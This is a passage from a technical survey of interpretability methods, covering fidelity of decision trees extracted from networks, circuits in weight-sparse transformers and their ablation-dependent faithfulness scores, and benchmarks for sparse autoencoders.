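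Leaving out unused patterns also limits where the tree is exact, because it has no route for a new input whose pattern never occurred in the dataset. The dataset in these experiments included the test examples, so the perfect match on them was guaranteed, whereas Craven wanted fidelity measured on examples that the extraction algorithm hadn't seen. Monke and colleagues suggest either adding missing routes as they arise, which requires keeping the original network, or removing only patterns that no input can produce, which takes far more computation. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) takes the stricter approach and constructs trees that match a network on all possible inputs.

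Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are too complex to understand and condense them into a score for each feature. They also apply three common feature attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, to each network and its equivalent tree. All three rely only on a model's outputs, so they should give nearly the same scores for both. BreakDown's scores usually differed by less than 5% on regression tasks, but by more than 200% on three of the classification tasks. Monke and colleagues suggest that classification boundaries or very small average scores could be the cause. The missing routes may also contribute, since these methods query a model on artificial inputs, where the network and the tree need not agree.

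### Real, artificial and shifted inputs

Every fidelity score depends on the inputs used to calculate it. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict credit card default from a dataset of 30,000 clients in Taiwan. To simulate an outsider who can query the network but can't see the clients' records, they queried it on 10,000 artificial clients and fitted a tree to its predictions. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the artificial clients and 25.3% on the real ones.

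The tree first tests whether a past payment exceeded 373,000, which is true of only six real clients. Another 29,928 end up in a single leaf that predicts default. The artificial clients were spread over a range where hardly any real ones exist, so the tree learned distinctions that don't matter in practice.

Since the tree predicts default for all but seven real clients, its fidelity of 25.3% is almost exactly the share for whom the network predicts default. Always answering "no default" would therefore score about 74.7%. Marton and colleagues propose an alternative, I-Net, in which a second network takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a tree, without any queries. Its tree has a fidelity of 75.8% on the credit data, which is three times that of the failed tree but only about one percentage point better than always answering "no default".

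The comparison was repeated on eight datasets. The first three columns show results for trees fitted to queries from different artificial distributions. All scores are average fidelities, in per cent, on real test data.

| Dataset | Mixed | Uniform | Normal | I-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 95.5 |
| Medical insurance | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Breast cancer, original | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 97.1 |
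| Breast cancer, diagnostic | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 80.4 |
| Heart disease | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
| House loans | 77.1 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 100.0 |
| Credit card default | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 75.8 |

On the original breast cancer data, switching from mixed to normal queries lowers fidelity from 84% to 32%. The score with normal queries was exactly the same in all ten trials, which suggests that each tree gave every real patient the same answer. No artificial distribution is best in every case, and an outsider without real data can't tell which tree to trust.

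Marton and colleagues argue that an explanation should match the network where real data are common, and that its behaviour on inputs that never occur matters little. This is reasonable when the explanation is meant to summarise how the network behaves on typical inputs. Artificial inputs suit other questions better. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, evaluates explanations of single predictions on inputs generated around the case being explained, because the aim is to describe how the network behaves near that case.

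Even when fidelity is measured on real data, the score can change with the population. Suppose a tree matches a network on 98% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones. Its fidelity is 95% in a hospital where 10% of patients are older and 81% in one where 60% are, although neither the tree nor the network has changed. *RECAST* tests this kind of shift, using census data from California in 2018 for training and from Michigan in 2014 for evaluation. A baseline copy matched the original model on 86.4% of the Michigan cases with 100 queries and 86.0% with 150, while its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.0%. Measuring how the shift from California to Michigan affected fidelity would require the same copy's fidelity in California.

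Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, distinguish fidelity on a particular set of examples from the probability of agreement under the distribution that produced them. They work out how many queries guarantee the second. In the simplest case, where the tree matches the model on every query, the number is

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H| / \delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

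where $|H|$ is the number of trees the algorithm could have returned, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Choosing three tests from 100 candidates gives a million combinations, ignoring the tree's shape. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that requires 337 queries. A tree with 30 tests requires about 2,800, so a shorter tree is easier to vouch for as well as easier to read.

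The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate trees matches the model exactly, which is doubtful when the model is a large network and the tree is small. It also covers only the distribution that the queries came from, so it would not have prevented the credit card tree's failure. Checking a finished tree on new, real cases does not require an exact match. At a fidelity of 0.90, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 cases and 2 with 1,000.

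### The same answers from a different computation

Even a tree that matches a network on every possible input may reach its answers in another way. Take two features $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and a network that outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of the features $a$ and $b$ is on, and 0 otherwise. One decision tree reproduces this by testing $a$ and then $b$, another by testing $b$ and then $a$. Both have a fidelity of 1 on any data, but they would give a reader different ideas of which feature the network uses first. The network actually starts by adding the two together.

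The difference matters when someone alters the network. Removing the second unit makes the network output 2 when both features are on. Neither tree has a part corresponding to this unit, so neither can predict the change. Testing an account of the mechanism requires ablating internal parts, as researchers do with sparse language models.

Other kinds of model can also produce identical outputs through different computations. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles any such forest into one tree that gives the same outputs without voting. Comparing two trees is quick, but deciding whether a tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

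RENTT's trees are closer to the network's mechanism than fitted trees are, because each test corresponds to the state of a real unit. But the network computes each unit once, with one set of weights, while the tree repeats that unit's test in many branches, with different weights in each. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. Changing one weight in such a network could change thousands of tests in the tree.

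Whether a mismatch in mechanism makes an explanation unfaithful depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, so two tests can disagree because they measure different things. They describe a test by the comparisons it makes, which results count as favourable and how it combines the results. They developed this scheme for explanations of single predictions, but it also suits fidelity. Using real or artificial clients changes the comparisons, and reporting fidelity by class changes how the results are combined. The scheme does not cover tests that alter the model itself.

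Their case study shows why matching outputs may not be enough. Lenders in the United States must tell applicants the principal reasons they were rejected. Suppose late payments and high balances nearly always occur together, and a network relies on balances. A tree that tests for late payments could match almost every rejection and still give applicants the wrong reason. Someone who then began paying on time might be rejected again.

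The same limitation applies when comparing penalties. If an engineer added a thousand units to a network in pairs whose effects cancel out, its predictions wouldn't change, so the fitted tree, its path length and its fidelity would stay the same. But anyone tracing the computation would have thousands more connections to follow.

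## Language models trained with few connections

Researchers usually explain a language model one behaviour at a time, by finding a circuit for each. The size of the explanation is the number of units or connections in the circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code to test whether a model with very few connections has smaller circuits than an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

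### Holding most weights at zero

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which consist of ordinary units, process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the channels and add their results back. The model then converts the last token's channels into a probability for every possible next token.

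An L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero but doesn't fix how many reach it. Gao and colleagues set that number directly. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the share they keep falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also tried a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

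### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is an MLP unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they give every node an on-off switch and train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so they substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. They then look for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

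The method turns a node off by mean ablation, which freezes the node's output at its average over the pretraining data. Suppose a node outputs 3 inside brackets and 1 elsewhere, and a tenth of all tokens are inside brackets. Its average output is 1.2, so freezing it there removes the information about brackets but keeps the average level that later layers received during pretraining.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

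Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, so the two predicted ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any target task loss.

At a fixed width, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves this trade-off, giving smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because training can select from more possible connections and each unit has fewer non-zero ones. They haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

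The edge count favours sparse models by construction, much as path length favoured tree regularisation. Pruning removes nodes, and every non-zero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If a circuit keeps 10 channels and 20 units that read from them, a dense model has 200 edges between them, even if most of those weights hardly matter, while a sparse model with a tenth of those weights has 20. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so in both models would make the comparison fairer.

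Counting nodes instead of edges avoids this bias. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes in a replication with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, though it varies by task.

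### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues explain all of it. It works in two steps:

1. **Detecting the quotation mark.** An early MLP layer has two relevant units. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. **Copying its type.** In an attention layer, the current token has a query and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the layer copies. Here the first unit supplies the key and the second supplies the value, while the query is constant. The layer therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token. A positive result favours a double closing mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

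Explaining a circuit at this level took a researcher about a day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand. Gao and colleagues did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so this explanation leaves out 32 of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across the whole pretraining dataset.

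A second circuit led to a testable prediction. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Four open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same four among 200 tokens give 0.02. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model makes this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original task, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs not used to find the circuit.

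### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Two tests check whether a circuit is faithful. One ablates everything except the circuit to see whether it is sufficient for the task, and the other ablates only the circuit to see whether it is necessary. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both tests. Passing the sufficiency test is largely guaranteed, since pruning searches for circuits that reach the target loss. Passing the necessity test is more informative because the search doesn't optimise for it.

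A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a second route to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 story prompts. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the target word, but removing the circuit reduced that probability at least fivefold for only 11 prompts. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, but much of the probability remained without it, which suggests redundant routes.

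Random circuits help to show whether these effects are specific. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way of training existing models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, removing the circuit for one task reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits was compared with 100 random ones of the same size and beat them all. This test is easy to pass, however, because a random set of connections is unlikely to do anything useful.

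### Scores that depend on the replacement

Both tests replace whatever they remove with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name "Mary".

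The usual score for this circuit is its logit gap between the correct and the wrong name, divided by the full model's gap. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the score rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, which means the circuit's gap was larger than the full model's. Other reasonable settings gave scores below 0%.

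Removing nodes and removing connections test a circuit differently. If two nodes belong to the circuit but the connection between them does not, a test that removes nodes leaves that connection working. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend testing a circuit by removing whichever it is defined by, nodes or connections.

The percentage also depends on whether we average the gaps before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between prompts for the IOI circuit.

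Sometimes the replacement value determines what the task is. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero destroys the information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit when values are set to zero, but not when they are taken from another input. Miller and colleagues argue that neither answer is wrong until one decides whether working out positions is part of the task.

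Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation for a related reason. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping values between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit can omit the part that copies it and still score well. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than mean ablation. It requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on the pretraining data without affecting the result, and Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully meet that standard.

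### A shared benchmark for finding circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the tasks, replacement values and scoring so that researchers could compare methods for finding circuits. Their faithfulness score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit gap, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. They calculate $f$ for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. One of their two summary measures is the area between this curve and 1, so 0 is best and a circuit that overshoots the model loses points. The other is the area under the curve, which rewards overshooting.

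The table shows the first measure on IOI for one family of search methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each part. The final scoring always used values from a changed prompt.

| Parts ranked | Replacement during search | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Changed prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Connections | Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
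| Nodes | Changed prompt | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Random connections | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Searching with mean values gave worse scores on every model. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search no longer matched the scoring. Nodes scored even worse, probably because the benchmark counts all of each node's outgoing connections.

The smallest circuits barely affect these scores. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a method that recovered nothing in that range would score just 0.01 lower.

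Later results suggest that better selection alone won't solve the problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out parts with unstable effects and combining several methods worked particularly well in a 2025 competition on the benchmark. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), found sets of connections with much higher total importance scores than a simple greedy search did, but the circuits weren't significantly more faithful, perhaps because the scores are inaccurate.

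The replacement value still matters for newer models. *Circuit Condensation* reports circuits that work when the replacement values come from a changed prompt. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing a Python function's documentation scored 0.00, while one for another model scored 0.92.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori found that setting removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their mean activation. On the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the circuit had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with means, so the replacement value alone can change the size of an explanation about tenfold.

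Drori's remaining experiments used zeros, and they raise serious doubts about pruning. In one, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No English text follows this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time. Pruning had assembled a new behaviour from parts of the model. Removing the circuit would probably expose this, because a model that doesn't follow the rule can't get worse at following it.

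Pruning can also find the wrong rule for a real task. In a simplified version of IOI, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

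Part of the problem is a step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Pruning leaves smaller values, so this step scales them up more, and a weak signal from a few nodes can determine the prediction. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also improved their results on same-gender prompts for a large model but worsened them for a smaller one.

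Researchers responding to Drori suggested removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one exact set of removals. This seems a sensible remedy, though no one has yet shown that the gap between sparse and dense models remains with this change. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that sparse training is. The experiments are also weaker evidence against the original circuits, because mean ablation may produce more faithful circuits.

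In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) give evidence that doesn't rely on pruning. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe when each removal mattered, for example at the words "import" and "from". To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. The description passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

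Of the non-zero weights sampled from the OpenAI model, 15% had a description that was reliable on new text. For the models Drori trained on stories, the figures were 9.6% for a sparse model and 1.5% for a dense one with the same architecture. This supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, although most of the sampled weights still had no reliable description. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Dense models may do badly partly because they spread each job over many weights, so no single weight has a clear role.

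### Small circuits in dense models

A pruning method can find a small circuit only if the model's computation uses few of the units that the method prunes. Suppose a dense model stores the type of a quotation mark equally in two residual channels, so both have to stay in the circuit. Rotating the residual stream can usually put the same information in a single channel, and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The circuit then needs one channel instead of two. Training a sparse model favours storing each concept in a single channel, because using more channels takes more nonzero weights.

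*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a circuit depends heavily on which units researchers measure. The paper studies how Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with about 8 billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier researchers had often measured the output of a whole MLP layer, after it has mixed its units together. Measuring the individual units before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method, about 200 units were almost completely sufficient and necessary for the agreement. These circuits were as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler parts.

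So a dense model can have a small circuit that some searches miss. This doesn't overturn the 16-fold result, because Gao and colleagues pruned individual MLP units in both models and found much smaller circuits with trained switches than with a ranking by gradients. The count of 200 units also excludes the attention and residual channels that Gao and colleagues included.

The dense circuit looks much less simple when one counts connections. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement tasks, while the string-closing circuit has nine. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a person can follow nine connections, not 100,000. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

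### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's few non-zero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

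Later work has used less sparse models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights that suggest steps in formal proofs. In the sparsest of these, 90% of the weights are zero, so the share of non-zero weights is roughly 100 times that in the sparsest OpenAI models.

A sparse model might instead help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

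## Sparse autoencoders trained with different penalties

Training a language model with few connections takes a lot of compute, and it produces a new model instead of explaining one that people already use. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an existing model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty applies only to this second network, so the choice of penalty doesn't change the language model or its accuracy. The tradeoff is between how simple the explanation is and how much of the original activations it preserves.

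### Rewriting activations as a few features

Let $x$ be the list of channel values for one token. The autoencoder works in two steps:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $h$, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary. Nearly all of these numbers should be zero. The decoder then approximately reconstructs $x$ from $h$. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, the pattern of channel values that the feature contributes when it is active.

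The dictionary usually has many more features than the model has channels. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 residual channels, and researchers have trained dictionaries of about 65,000 features for it. They use large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept a direction that involves many channels. If the hypothesis is right, single channels are hard to interpret because each helps represent many unrelated concepts, while a dictionary feature might represent just one.

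### What each scheme penalises

The original scheme adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

This penalty is the sum of the feature activations, not of the weights. It switches off weak features, as intended, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose that one feature is present with true strength $a$ and that its direction has length 1. The loss is then $(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is lowest at $h = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and a feature of strength 0.4 gets zero. Reducing $h$ slightly below 3 adds almost nothing to the squared error but lowers the penalty at once, so the best reconstruction is always too weak. (Training holds the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the network could halve every activation, double every direction and pay half the penalty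 for the same output.)

Later schemes limit how many features are active without taxing their strength:

- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty at all. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit on average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The usual penalty counts the active features, whatever their strength.
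- **Matryoshka** trains nested dictionaries. The first features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do so, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions, and a rule such as BatchTopK limits the number of active features.

### Active features and loss recovered

The usual plot for comparing these schemes has the average number of active features per token, written $L_0$, on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the quality of the reconstruction, often as loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define this as

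$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal loss in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

High scores can be misleading because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the score is 0.97, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 10%. Many papers also report explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It measures how close the reconstruction is to the activations, whether or not the missing part affects the model's predictions.

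### Eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues doubted that a better curve on this plot meant a more useful explanation. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature, and so reach a perfect reconstruction with $L_0 = 1$ while explaining nothing. They trained more than 200 autoencoders under seven schemes, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and $L_0$ from 20 to 1,000. The language models were Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Besides loss recovered, SAEBench has seven tests:

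- **Automated interpretability:** a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate it.
- **Sparse probing:** a classifier has to detect a concept, such as sentiment, from one or a few features.
- **Feature absorption:** the test looks for gaps in general features, such as a "starts with S" feature that stays off for some words starting with S.
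- **RAVEL:** changing selected features should alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as the language people speak there.
- **Unlearning:** suppressing features related to biology should remove knowledge of biology and little else.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** removing a few features should cure a classifier of a bias, such as using gender to guess profession.
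- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** removing the features for one class should harm the classifier for that class and spare the others.

On Gemma-2-2B, a scheme's reconstruction curve did not reliably predict its other results. Below 100 active features, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated (which has a separate mechanism for switching features on), Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the form of the penalty during training) and L1. Matryoshka ranked fifth but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. P-annealing recovered less loss than Gated but had less absorption. L1 came last, but with more than 200 active features it was the best scheme at detecting a concept from a single feature.

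Absorption can make an explanation sparser but worse. A passage about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature, but an autoencoder can activate only one by learning "pig" and "mammals other than pigs" instead. A reader who relies on the mammal feature will then miss the pigs. Larger dictionaries increased absorption under every scheme, though only slightly for Matryoshka, while generally improving loss recovered and automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues think Matryoshka's nested design helps because it makes the autoencoder learn general features alongside specific ones. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the tested concepts less well.

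### Testing the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, SAEBench contributor Chanin (2026) later found serious faults in SCR and TPP, two of the tests that Matryoshka won. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, its average TPP score was 0.094, and the scores of two autoencoders would need to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be detectable from a single run of each. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

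Chanin also generated artificial activations from known features, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. The correlation between SCR and how well an autoencoder had found the true features was +0.65 when the test removed 10 features, −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500. SAEBench's main results used 20, which is between the setting where better autoencoders tended to score higher and those where they tended to score lower. Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP.

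That leaves Matryoshka with three wins. The overall RAVEL score was highly repeatable. Single-feature probing scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that these scores fell within a narrow range. Chanin did not audit the absorption test.

The audit also complicates the finding about the reconstruction curve, because the curve cannot predict a score that is mostly noise. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures separated them reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure small gains in reconstruction precisely but have few ways to tell whether those gains matter.

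### Counting bits instead of features

The number of active features ($L_0$) is an incomplete measure of simplicity because it ignores the size of the dictionary. Suppose two autoencoders both have an $L_0$ of 50, but one has a dictionary of 4,096 features and the other has 1,048,576. Identifying one feature takes $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits in the first and 20 bits in the second, so listing all 50 takes 600 bits and 1,000 bits respectively. A code that ignored the order of the list would save about 214 bits in each case, so the gap would stay close to 400 bits.

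Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest total description among those that reconstruct equally well. Their upper bound for one token is

$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $B$ is the number of bits needed for each activation's strength. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 channel values directly takes 5,376.

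Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. The published figure seems to come from multiplying by the 7 bits instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by 30% rather than a factor of ten. It also has an unfair advantage, as they acknowledge, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing.

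Description length can also be used to decide when a dictionary should split its features. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of tokens, independently. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.20 features are active per token. Using three features instead, for "A only", "B only" and "both", lowers the average to 0.19, so the split is better if we count active features. Description length here is the sum of the features' entropies, where a feature's entropy is the average number of bits needed to state whether it is on. The split raises this sum from 0.938 bits to 0.954, so two features are better by this measure. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the split would reduce description length too.

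Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea only on handwritten digits. The shortest description used features resembling pen strokes, while sparser autoencoders learned nearly whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments. They leave the size of the dictionary out of the formula because it has to be sent only once. Its size is harder to ignore for a person, who would need to understand the labels of a million features.

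### Trained features against random ones

A description can be short and easy to understand without revealing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model (6.9 billion weights), automated interpretability scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider in smaller models. Scores dropped almost to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding, the model's initial representation of it, with new random noise every time the token appeared.

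The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and the network needs no training to produce it. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features. In the table, "editing" refers to the RAVEL test.

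| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but they reach this conclusion by using the best baseline for each test. The baseline that matches on editing does worse on probing, and the one that comes closest on probing does much worse on editing. Across all their models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

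The "close to random" constraint also allows a lot of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). A direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some feature of the model, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 channels typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was not constrained and could learn as usual.

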